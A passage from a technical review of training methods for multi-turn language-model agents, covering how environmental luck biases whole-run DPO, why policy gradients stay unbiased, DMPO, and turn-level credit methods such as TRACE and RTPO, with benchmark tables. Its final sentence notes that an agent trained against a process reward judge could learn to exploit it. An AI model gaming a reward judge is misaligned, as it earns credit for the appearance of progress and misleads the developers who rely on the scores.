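compared with 1 for the safe action, so the policy takes the risk 99% of the time. The reweighting has also changed the luck. Among the reweighted risky runs, 99.6% are winners instead of 20%. If the agent could buy that luck, it would cost about 1.6 points of KL penalty and be well worth it, but the agent can't choose how the environment replies.

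Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, describe this error in general terms. An agent that exponentiates whole-trajectory rewards acts as if it could choose any transition, subject only to a log-probability penalty, which encourages it to bet on unlikely good outcomes. Their corrected version averages over the environment's randomness before exponentiating, which gives the 60% in this example.

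| Method | Probability of taking the risk | Average score minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 50% | 0.20 |
| Correct policy | 60% | 0.22 |
| DPO on whole runs | 41% | 0.15 |
| Weighting whole runs by $e^{r(\tau)}$ | 99% | −0.23 |

The last two methods both do worse than no training. They also err in opposite directions, so we can't describe the bias simply as too much or too little caution. Reversing the signs makes DPO take the risky action too often. If that action scores +1 with probability 0.8 and −6 otherwise, its average score is −0.4 and the correct policy takes it 40% of the time, but DPO learns to take it 59% of the time. An agent gets this pattern of results from skipping a backup, which usually saves time but occasionally loses everything.

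The bias is small when chance changes the scores only a little. If every score in the original example were ten times smaller, DPO would learn a probability of 50.9% instead of the correct 51.0%. The bias is also less serious when runs either pass or fail. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%. DPO then learns to take the better action 59% of the time instead of the correct 60%. For a single pass-or-fail decision, the action more likely to succeed always wins more comparisons, so DPO ranks the two correctly. The bias is more dangerous with graded scores that have rare extremes, such as money gained or damage done.

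### Why policy gradients stay unbiased

On-policy policy gradients, which train on fresh runs from the current model, use the same masked log-probabilities as M-DPO but don't have this bias. The log-probability of a run is a sum of the agent's terms and the environment's terms, and the environment's terms don't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. Their gradient is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

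This holds for any environment. The score enters linearly, so good and bad luck cancel on average.

In the safe-or-risky example, suppose a single logit sets the probability of taking the risk, and the baseline is the average score of 0.2. At the reference policy the KL penalty has no gradient, and the three possible runs give these updates:

| Run | Probability | Score minus baseline | Update to the logit |
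|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, lucky | 0.1 | +5.8 | +2.9 |
| Risky, unlucky | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Safe | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The average update is +0.1, which is the true gradient and points towards the risky action. But the variance is 0.98, about 98 times the square of that average, so it takes an average over about 98 runs to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. All of the variance comes from luck in the risky action's score. If the action scored exactly 0.4 every time, every run would give an update of +0.1 and one run would be enough.

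This guarantee doesn't extend to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. With groups of two, the better run gets an advantage of +1 and the worse run −1, whether they differ by 6 points or by 1. The risky run is the worse one 80% of the time, so the average update favours the safe action, as it still does with groups of eight. A group with a lucky run has a large standard deviation, so the division shrinks the lucky run's advantage, which should count most. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, corrects the direction of the average update.

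*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves that the leave-one-out estimator used in RLOO remains unbiased under environmental noise, but notes that the result doesn't cover estimators that divide by the standard deviation.

### DMPO and the partition function that seemed not to cancel

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from a claim that seems to contradict the M-DPO derivation. They argue that DPO isn't suitable for several turns because the partition function $Z(s)$ depends on the current state and therefore can't cancel. Their method, DMPO, replaces the usual penalty with one on the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Penalising changes in occupancy leads to

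$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where a single constant $Z$ applies to all states. Two runs of different lengths still contain different numbers of copies of $\log Z$, so DMPO divides each run's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights. The transition probabilities cancel in the occupancy ratio, and the final loss is M-DPO with a weight on each turn. Counting turns from $t = 0$, the weight is

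$$\phi(t, T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^T}.$$

The first turn always has a weight of 1, and later turns have lower weights. In a run of ten turns, the last turn's weight is about 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and approaches 0.1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. DMPO therefore reduces to M-DPO, which weights all turns equally, only when the run has one turn.

The conflict over cancellation comes from using different formulas for the best policy. Shi and colleagues take the one-step formula, $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}/Z(s)$, and apply it to each turn. The sum over a run then contains $\beta \log Z(s_t)$ for every state visited. Two runs visit different states, so these terms don't cancel.

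But the one-step formula ignores the future. The correct multi-turn policy has $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ in the exponent, and $V^*(s_t)$ equals $\beta \log Z(s_t)$. When replies are deterministic and the score comes at the end, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ equals $\beta \log Z(s_{t+1})$ in every turn before the last. Each turn therefore contributes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \beta \log Z(s_{t+1}) - \beta \log Z(s_t).$$

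As in the token derivation, these differences cancel within a run except for the first partition function, which cancels when two runs are compared. Random replies break the cancellation within a run because $Q^*$ then contains the average of $\beta \log Z(s_{t+1})$ instead of its actual value, and the difference between the two is the leftover term.

The usual penalty works in a deterministic environment, but DMPO's penalty doesn't solve the problem in a random one. With a single decision, DMPO is identical to DPO, so it also learns 41% in the safe-or-risky example. Like weighting whole runs, its formula for the best occupancy makes states reached by lucky replies more common, which may be impossible through any choice of actions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their optimum can be unreachable and describe the loss as an approximation. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*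 (2024) also derives a DPO loss with an occupancy penalty, but it needs deterministic transitions to simplify the remaining terms.

DMPO's weights may be useful in practice for other reasons. Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and on text versions of elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). In the first experiment, the preferred runs came from experts, and the rejected ones were flawed runs in which the model often repeated actions or wrote meaningless words. The table shows average rewards between 0 and 1.

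| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by small margins, and DPO did clearly better in one. With the flawed runs removed, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for ETO, a method that repeatedly collects runs and trains on them with DPO. On the other two tests, their scores differed by less than 0.01.

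Two further results suggest that DMPO helps because it gives little weight to long stretches of repetitive text at the end of bad runs. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best when the data included the flawed runs, and larger values worked best without them. DPO's performance also fell rapidly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. The model produced the repetitive text itself, so these experiments don't test whether DMPO can handle randomness in the environment.

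### How random are real tools?

A calculator or an isolated code interpreter normally gives the same output for the same input, but live websites, shared databases and people don't. Even rare faults affect many long runs. If 1% of tool calls fail at random, about 40% of runs with 50 calls include at least one failure.

Developers already use multi-turn DPO in environments with random replies. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model on ten groups of tasks, masking the environment's tokens. In four of the groups, including customer service and twenty questions, another language model writes the replies. Hidden information also acts like randomness. In twenty questions, the secret word is fixed before the game starts, but the agent can't see it. If the word is "apple", a run that guesses "apple" immediately by luck beats one that asks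 a well-chosen question.

The way developers choose pairs can make the bias larger. Tajwar and colleagues pair the best run on each task with a random run that did worse. Under this rule, DPO trained on runs from the reference policy in the safe-or-risky example would learn to take the risk 20% of the time with two runs per task, 43% with eight and 94% with 32. With more runs, the best one is more likely to have been lucky. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of whole runs, similarly pairs the two highest-scoring runs on each task with the two lowest. Selecting extremes is harmless if the scores reflect only the agent's choices, but if chance also affects the scores, it selects for luck too.

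Recent experiments with unreliable tools used reinforcement learning, not DPO. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training, then tested the agents without failures. Lower failure rates made little difference, but performance fell clearly when 10% of calls failed. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of successful runs to learn from, which is a data problem rather than a bias in the objective.

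*CLEANER* (2026) reports that spikes in tool failures during training coincided with drops in accuracy on the 2025 AIME. This correlation is hard to interpret because an agent that writes bad code also causes tool failures. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, reports that rStar2-Agent became more efficient and reliable after its developers reduced noise from its coding tools.

None of these experiments isolates the leftover term in DPO. A direct test would be to train M-DPO twice on the same tasks, once with random replies and once with each action's score replaced by its average over many replies. If each run has one decision, the correct policy is the same in both cases, so any lasting difference would be due to the bias.

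### Separating choices from luck

One remedy is to estimate the leftover term and put it back into the loss. Xiong and colleagues propose training a network to predict values, estimating the luck in each run from it, and using the result as a margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( u + C(\tau^w) - C(\tau^l) \big),$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two policy terms. In the safe-or-risky example, the correct policy has a difference of 0.4 in favour of the risky run. Adding the luck of +5.6 or −1.4 gives 6 or −1, the true difference in score, so the loss is lowest at 60%. They left the method to future work. It also gives up much of DPO's simplicity.

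Averaging over replies that didn't happen is difficult because one observed reply shows the value of the state it led to, but not the value the agent could have expected. Pan and Schölkopf train a second network to model the possible next states. They then fit the starting value, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of luck together, requiring the effects of luck to average zero over the possible replies. Their experiments used simple video games, and predicting the replies of a website or a customer is much harder.

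In reinforcement learning, a value network can reduce noise without having to correct a bias. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a critic on the model's own runs and uses it to turn a pass-or-fail result into a separate advantage for each segment of tool use.

Repeating runs from the same state avoids having to model the environment. In the example, the risky action's score has a standard deviation of 2.8. Averaging 20 risky runs before each comparison reduces this to 0.63, and DPO then learns 59% instead of 41%. The developer needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy for a simulator but often impossible for a live website, and an agent can't send the same customer the same first email 20 times.

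Restorable environments also allow comparisons between two actions in the same state. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) builds 1,150 such pairs. It applies the DPO loss only to the turns where the two runs diverge and uses the rest of each run to determine which is preferred. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) also compares branches from shared states, using the results of runs that continue from each branch.

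Same-state comparisons remove luck from before the branch, because both runs share that history, but not luck from after it. The safe and risky runs already start from the same state, and DPO still learns 41% from single results. These comparisons therefore need either deterministic continuations or several continuations per branch.

Sakib tested a way to make runs comparable that uses fewer resources, which is to expose all the runs in a group to the same random events. If a database call fails for one run, it also fails for every other run in the group that makes the same call. This removes score differences caused by some runs facing a harder environment than others. But it doesn't always reduce the noise in the gradient. In one example, a grader marks 10% of successes as failures. Sharing those errors across a group reduces the variance of score differences by 9% but more than doubles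 the variance of the gradient, because one error can now remove the signal from the entire group.

In the main experiment, a 2-billion-parameter agent handled customer requests in a simulated back office where a quarter of tool calls went wrong. Sharing the faults reduced the gradient's variance by 40% to 63% at the checkpoints measured. The final success rate was higher in each of three training runs, by 5.1 percentage points on average, but the experiment did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning. When the noise came from the grader instead, sharing it made almost no difference to learning.

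## When do agents need credit for each turn?

Turn-level credit helps an agent most when only a few turns in a long run affect the result and the training method can identify them. Otherwise, giving every turn the run's final score is noisy but often competitive. Most published turn-level methods beat whole-run training by one to eight percentage points, but they usually also change the reward, the data or the amount of sampling.

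### One score for a long run

Agent runs can be long. Zhang cites agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software. If one wrong tool call in turn 3 ruins a run, GRPO gives dozens of sensible later turns the same penalty as the wrong call.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a run's advantage into three parts, as seen from turn $k$:

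$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q^\pi(s_k, a_k)}_{\text{what happened later}} + \underbrace{A^\pi(s_k, a_k)}_{\text{this turn}} + \underbrace{V^\pi(s_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{what happened earlier}}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs. In one run, it reaches a state from which it would succeed 90% of the time, then takes a careless action that lowers this to 60%, and succeeds anyway. The chance of success rose by 0.5 before the careless action, fell by 0.3 because of it, and rose by 0.4 afterward. Training that treats the whole run as one action gives every turn the total, so it rewards the careless turn with +0.6.

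The first and last parts add noise to the gradient for that turn but don't change its average over many runs. The practical question is how many runs it takes to average the noise out.

### How routine turns add noise

Many of an agent's choices make little difference. Once a coding agent has decided to look at the failing tests, for example, it can run the full test suite or only the tests that failed, with much the same result. But its decision about whether a bug is in the parser or the optimiser may determine whether it succeeds. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call turns with little effect on the outcome routine, and turns that may decide it critical. They define decision density $\rho$ as the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

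A turn is routine if every action the policy might take leads to the same distribution of final scores. Equal average scores aren't enough, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can favour one of two actions with the same average.

Let $u_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the action in turn $t$, and $\hat A$ the advantage of the whole run. The whole-run gradient estimate has two parts:

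$$\hat A \sum_{t\ \text{critical}} u_t \;+\; \hat A \sum_{t\ \text{routine}} u_t.$$

The routine turns add nothing to the average update, like the irrelevant token in the two-token example, but they add noise that grows with their number. A turn-level estimator with exact advantages has none of this noise.

Pernot and Retault measure the quality of an estimate by its signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. They keep the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. The signal stays about the same, while the variance of the whole-run estimate grows with the length of the run, so

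$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{run}}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Reducing the density from 1 to 1/100 would therefore make the turn-level advantage ten times as large.

This result assumes that the critical part of the task doesn't change as routine turns are added, and that the policy still varies its actions in routine turns. It also assumes that the runs in a group don't all get the same score, because GRPO has no gradient when they do. Policies often become nearly deterministic late in training, which reduces the noise from routine turns. Pernot and Retault therefore present the formula as an upper limit on the gain from turn-level credit.

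Errors in the critic bring some of the noise back. If they add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn to the gradient, the ratio becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$. At a density of $\rho = 0.02$, this expression is 7.1 for a perfect critic, 5.0 for $\sigma^2 = 0.02$ and 2.1 for $\sigma^2 = 0.2$. The formula doesn't account for systematic bias in the critic.

### What the door experiment showed

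Pernot and Retault tested the theory in a simple game. The player passes four critical points, each with four doors, only one of which is correct. The final score is the fraction of correct choices. Up to 50 routine turns, in which all four paths are equivalent, separate these points. The policy was a transformer with about 30,000 parameters, not a language-model agent. Pernot and Retault did not measure decision density in real agent tasks.

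| | Density 1 (4 turns) | Density 1/51 (204 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, turn-level relative to whole-run | 2.30 | 17.41 |
| Training steps needed, whole-run relative to turn-level | 1.02 | 2.14 |

The fitted exponent was −0.508, very close to the predicted −0.5. But the experiment changed density and length together, so it can't show which of them matters. A direct calculation for this game suggests that length does. Before training, every choice is random. If each of the $T$ turns has its own four logits, and we ignore GRPO's normalisation, the ratio is

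$$\sqrt{\frac{3T - 1}{2}},$$

which is 2.35 for 4 turns and 17.48 for 204 turns, almost exactly as measured. The formula doesn't depend on how many turns are critical. The score that multiplies one door's gradient also depends on the other doors, so from the point of view of any one door, the other critical turns are noise as well. With 204 critical turns and no routine ones, the ratio would still be 17.48.

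Pernot and Retault conclude that a critic is unlikely to be worth using when density is high, even in long runs. Their experiment doesn't support the claim about long runs, because its only runs at density 1 had four turns.

The difference in training steps is also much smaller than the difference in signal-to-noise ratio. At the lowest density, whole-run training took about 225 steps to reach a score of 0.9, and turn-level training took 102. One reason is that the first row uses exact values, whereas training used estimates from eight fresh runs at every state visited. For a run of 204 turns, those estimates require sampling roughly 800 times as many turns as the run itself. Turn-level credit therefore halved the number of updates here, but it did not halve the total computation.

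### Whole-run training at its best

Whole-run training maximises the score the developer cares about, works in random environments and doesn't need a definition of partial progress. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents StarPO, which treats everything from the first observation to the last as one unit for training and can use GRPO or PPO.

Wang and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on four tasks with at most five turns, using models with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. PPO was more stable in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and in a slot-machine task. The slot-machine task has only one turn, so PPO's advantage there can't come from dividing credit among turns. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, probably because the player sometimes slips in a random direction, which makes values hard to estimate. GRPO was also stronger on the WebShop shopping site, where the model did well from the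 start.

In the simpler tasks, training often improved the agent at first and then collapsed. The model began to repeat the same reasoning template, scores within each group became nearly identical, and then gradients spiked. One remedy was to train only on the tasks where scores varied most between runs. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the runs delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. This filter doesn't change the whole-run objective, so instability alone doesn't prove that an agent needs turn-level rewards.

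Larger batches also help. In the terminal tasks described earlier, GRPO caught up with PPO once each update used 2,048 runs. Whole-run scores are therefore most attractive when runs take little compute to generate.

ETO applies DPO to whole runs, comparing successful ones with failed ones. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) tested it on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ETO reached 88.5%, compared with 86.4% for GRPO and 65.2% for imitating expert runs. It was less dependable on τ-bench retail, where the agent serves a simulated customer over many turns. It scored 32.6% there with the same model, but 20.9% with a 9-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. The simulated customer's replies may be one cause, because luck in the environment biases whole-run DPO, but the experiment doesn't test this.

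### Why splitting an action into tokens can change the problem

*Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (NeurIPS 2024) points out that optimising over an agent's tokens can differ from optimising over its complete actions.

Discounting later rewards per token gives an agent a reason to prefer short commands, even when the original task doesn't. Suppose two commands do exactly the same thing, but one has 4 tokens and the other 40. If the discount factor is 0.99 per action, later rewards have the same weight after either command. If it is 0.99 per token, their weight is $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$ after the short command and $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$ after the long one. Discounting only between actions, and not between the tokens of one action, solves the problem. It also doesn't arise without a discount, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

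Turn-PPO treats each turn as one action, so the critic estimates one value per turn instead of one per token. As with macro actions, fewer steps usually mean less reliance on the critic's predictions. According to Pernot and Retault, Turn-PPO attributes GRPO's instability over many turns to two problems: all turns get the same advantage even though they do different things, and estimates from a few sampled runs are noisy. The first problem calls for turn-level credit, but a larger batch can also address the second.

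### Five sources of turn-level credit

Other methods assign credit to each turn without an ordinary critic. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces GTPO. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method of the same name and also tests an older one, GiGPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved or an average over several tests. Each row has its own model and tasks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

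| Method | Source of a turn's credit | Test and model | GRPO | Turn-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Other runs that reached the same state | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 27.7 |
| GTPO | Rewards from that turn onwards | Five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| TRACE | Change in the probability of the right answer | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| RTPO | New runs from the same state | Eight tests of mathematics and question answering, Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 61.7 |
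| Agentic-DPO | An expert's action compared with the model's own | τ-bench retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0 | 41.4 |

GiGPO looks for states that occur in several runs of the same task. If three runs open the same product page and then take different actions, it compares what each action led to. This needs no critic and no extra runs, but it only works when states recur. That is likely on a small shopping site but unlikely in an open-ended search, where each query returns different text. This may be why GiGPO scored below GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents, although its developers had reported gains on other agent tasks.

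**GTPO** gives each turn its own reward and adds up the rewards from that turn onwards, discounting them by 0.9 per turn. Ding and colleagues used it to train a model on mathematics problems that the model could solve by running code, with at most three turns. GTPO also gives runs with wrong answers partial credit, up to half the reward for a correct answer, based on how similar their code is to the code in successful runs. GRPO didn't have this similarity information in the comparison.

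The ablation suggests that turn-level credit explains little of the improvement. GRPO averaged 43.9 on two of the tests. Switching to turn-level rewards without a discount raised this to 46.2, adding the discount lowered it to 45.3, and adding partial credit raised it to 46.9. But without a discount, every turn in a run free of format errors gets the final score as its return, so the switch hardly changes how credit is divided. It does change how advantages are normalised and how format errors are penalised. GRPO's version gave a correct answer zero if the run contained a format error, whereas GTPO subtracts 0.1 for each turn with one. These two changes more likely explain most of the gain.

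### Measuring progress towards a known answer

TRACE uses the correct answer as a measure of progress. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything in the run so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. The next turn's credit is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

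Reducing $d$ from 5.1 to 5.0 gives a credit of 0.02, but reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.69, because the second change halves the remaining gap. The credits in a run add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of tool calls, so adding useless searches doesn't raise the total.

A search may return only links, so the agent finds the useful evidence when it opens one. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight, and adds the result to GRPO's whole-run advantage. Spreading credit over too many turns can remove the benefit. The longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried scored 28.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below GRPO.

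This is one of the better-controlled comparisons because all methods used the same starting models, data, search tools and check of the final answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, TRACE averaged 34.0 over four search benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 29.5. With a 30-billion-parameter model, TRACE averaged 38.1 and GRPO 32.5. Three of the benchmarks used the live web, which the models hadn't seen in training.

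However, TRACE also gets more information from each correct answer. If all eight runs on a question fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them, while TRACE can still reward the run that came closest. The results come from single training runs. Tao and colleagues also compared settings on BrowseComp-Plus itself, so their tests on the other benchmarks are more convincing evidence that the improvement is real.

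TRACE's measure can also be wrong. A page that lists every candidate makes the correct answer more probable without providing evidence for it. Ruling out a wrong candidate is useful but may barely change the probability. The method also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for code changes across several files, which have no single correct text.

### Restarting from the same state

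RTPO saves the environment at the start of every turn and works backwards from the last turn. At each turn, it generates several new runs from the saved state, each with a different action, and compares their final scores. These runs share the same past, so the third part of the decomposition above is exactly zero. RTPO assigns the resulting credit only to the current turn's tokens. When training reaches an early turn, the model has already learned from the later ones, so the new runs continue as the improved model would.

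Li and colleagues describe the improvement over GRPO as 21.50%, which is the difference between RTPO's 66.78% relative gain over the untrained model and GRPO's 45.28%. RTPO's accuracy was 61.7%, 8 percentage points higher than GRPO's 53.7%.

Part of that lead comes from how RTPO stores context, not from turn-level credit. Agents often work from a shortened history to save space, but training then computes the probabilities of their actions as if they had seen the full history. RTPO avoids this mismatch by storing the exact context, while the baselines in the main comparison did not. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave every method the full history on four mathematics tests. RTPO then averaged 79.1%, ARPO (which also branches runs) 78.2%, and SeeUPO 76.3%. In the main experiment, RTPO had averaged 53.4% on these tests and SeeUPO 48.8%, so having the full history mattered far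 more than the choice between these methods. The controlled comparison left out GRPO, so it doesn't show how much RTPO's credit assignment gains over a whole-run score.

Restarting also takes a lot of sampling. With seven new runs from each turn, a 10-turn task needs extra sampling equal to about 35 complete runs, and a 64-turn task needs about 224. A developer could instead give GRPO that many complete runs, which would greatly reduce its noise.

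### Comparing actions instead of runs

Agentic-DPO learns from an expert's runs. At each state in a run, the model proposes four actions. Chen and Yuille discard any that match the expert's action, then use DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's action over the most probable remaining one. The two actions share a history, so the starting value cancels, as in Step-DPO. The method doesn't execute any of these actions, so randomness in the environment can't affect which one is preferred.

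On τ-bench retail, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% with plain imitation, 41.4% with Agentic-DPO and 40.0% with GRPO. The gap between the last two is within the variation between training runs. Their difference in training time is more important. Compared with an imitation step, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with GRPO, which has to generate new trajectories.

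Agentic-DPO also shows the model the same decision in several formats, for example with different tool names. On StableToolBench, with a 2-billion-parameter model, this alone raised imitation learning's score from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method reached 90.9%. On τ-bench, with the largest model, the formats added only 2 points to imitation learning's score, and most of the gain came from comparing actions.

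The method assumes that any action that differs from the expert's is worse. This is false in a routine turn. If the expert ran the full test suite and the model proposed running only the failing test, training would make a good action less likely. This may do little harm to the success rate, but it uses training on choices that don't matter. The method also trains the agent only on states that the expert visited, so it can't teach the agent to recover from mistakes the expert never made.

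*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares turns without an expert. The method generates four runs per question, chooses the best and the worst, and matches similar turns between them. It then applies DPO to each matched pair as well as to the whole runs. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on two search tests, a test for general assistants (GAIA) and a mathematics contest. Flow-GRPO gives every turn the run's final score.

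| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| DPO on whole runs | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO on whole runs and matched turns | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |

Adding the matched turns improved DPO by 14 points on average. But the labels contain no new information about individual turns, because every turn of the better run counts as preferred. A good search in a failed run is therefore labeled worse than a mediocre one in a successful run. Diffusion-DPO similarly assumes that every denoising step of the preferred image is preferred. The matched turns also start from different states, so one action may look better only because earlier turns led to a better state.

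Flow-GRPO came within 3 points of the matched-turn method on average, even though it gives every turn the same credit. So the lack of turn-level credit can't fully explain the weak result of whole-run DPO. Truong and colleagues raised their own method's scores further, to between 41.7% and 81.6% on these tests, by giving more weight to pairs the model still got wrong.

### What turn-level credit assumes

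GiGPO and RTPO assume that the states they compare are the same, which a matching transcript doesn't guarantee. If a coding agent has deleted a file, feeding the earlier text back into the model doesn't restore the file. Zhang therefore distinguishes between replaying the text, restoring the model's internal state and restoring the environment, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much their results vary by chance.

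Zhang also shows that a transcript may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden fact is true half the time, an expert who can see it chooses action 1 when it is true and action 0 when it is false, and every run succeeds. The transcripts don't show what the other action would have done in each case, so either action could be better on average. This is a risk when an agent learns from people who could see more than the transcript contains. It is less of a problem when the agent generates its own runs, because an agent that sees only the transcript can't match its action to the hidden fact. Comparing enough of those runs does show which action works better on average.

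Turn-PPO needs a critic whose errors are small compared with the differences in value between actions. The Frozen Lake results suggest that such a critic is hardest to learn in random environments, where turn-level credit would otherwise help separate the agent's choices from its luck. Restarting from saved states avoids the need for a learned critic, but in a random environment it requires several runs per action.

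A judge can score each turn without repeated states or restarts, but its scores have to reflect real progress. *ToolComp* (2025) provides tool-use problems with human-checked labels for both intermediate steps and final answers. When reward models ranked several runs on each problem, process reward models put a correct run first more often than outcome reward models. The improvement was 19% for runs from a base model and 11% for runs from a fine-tuned one. These figures are for choosing among finished runs, not for training. In training, an agent could learn to exploit the judge, as with process reward models for mathematics.
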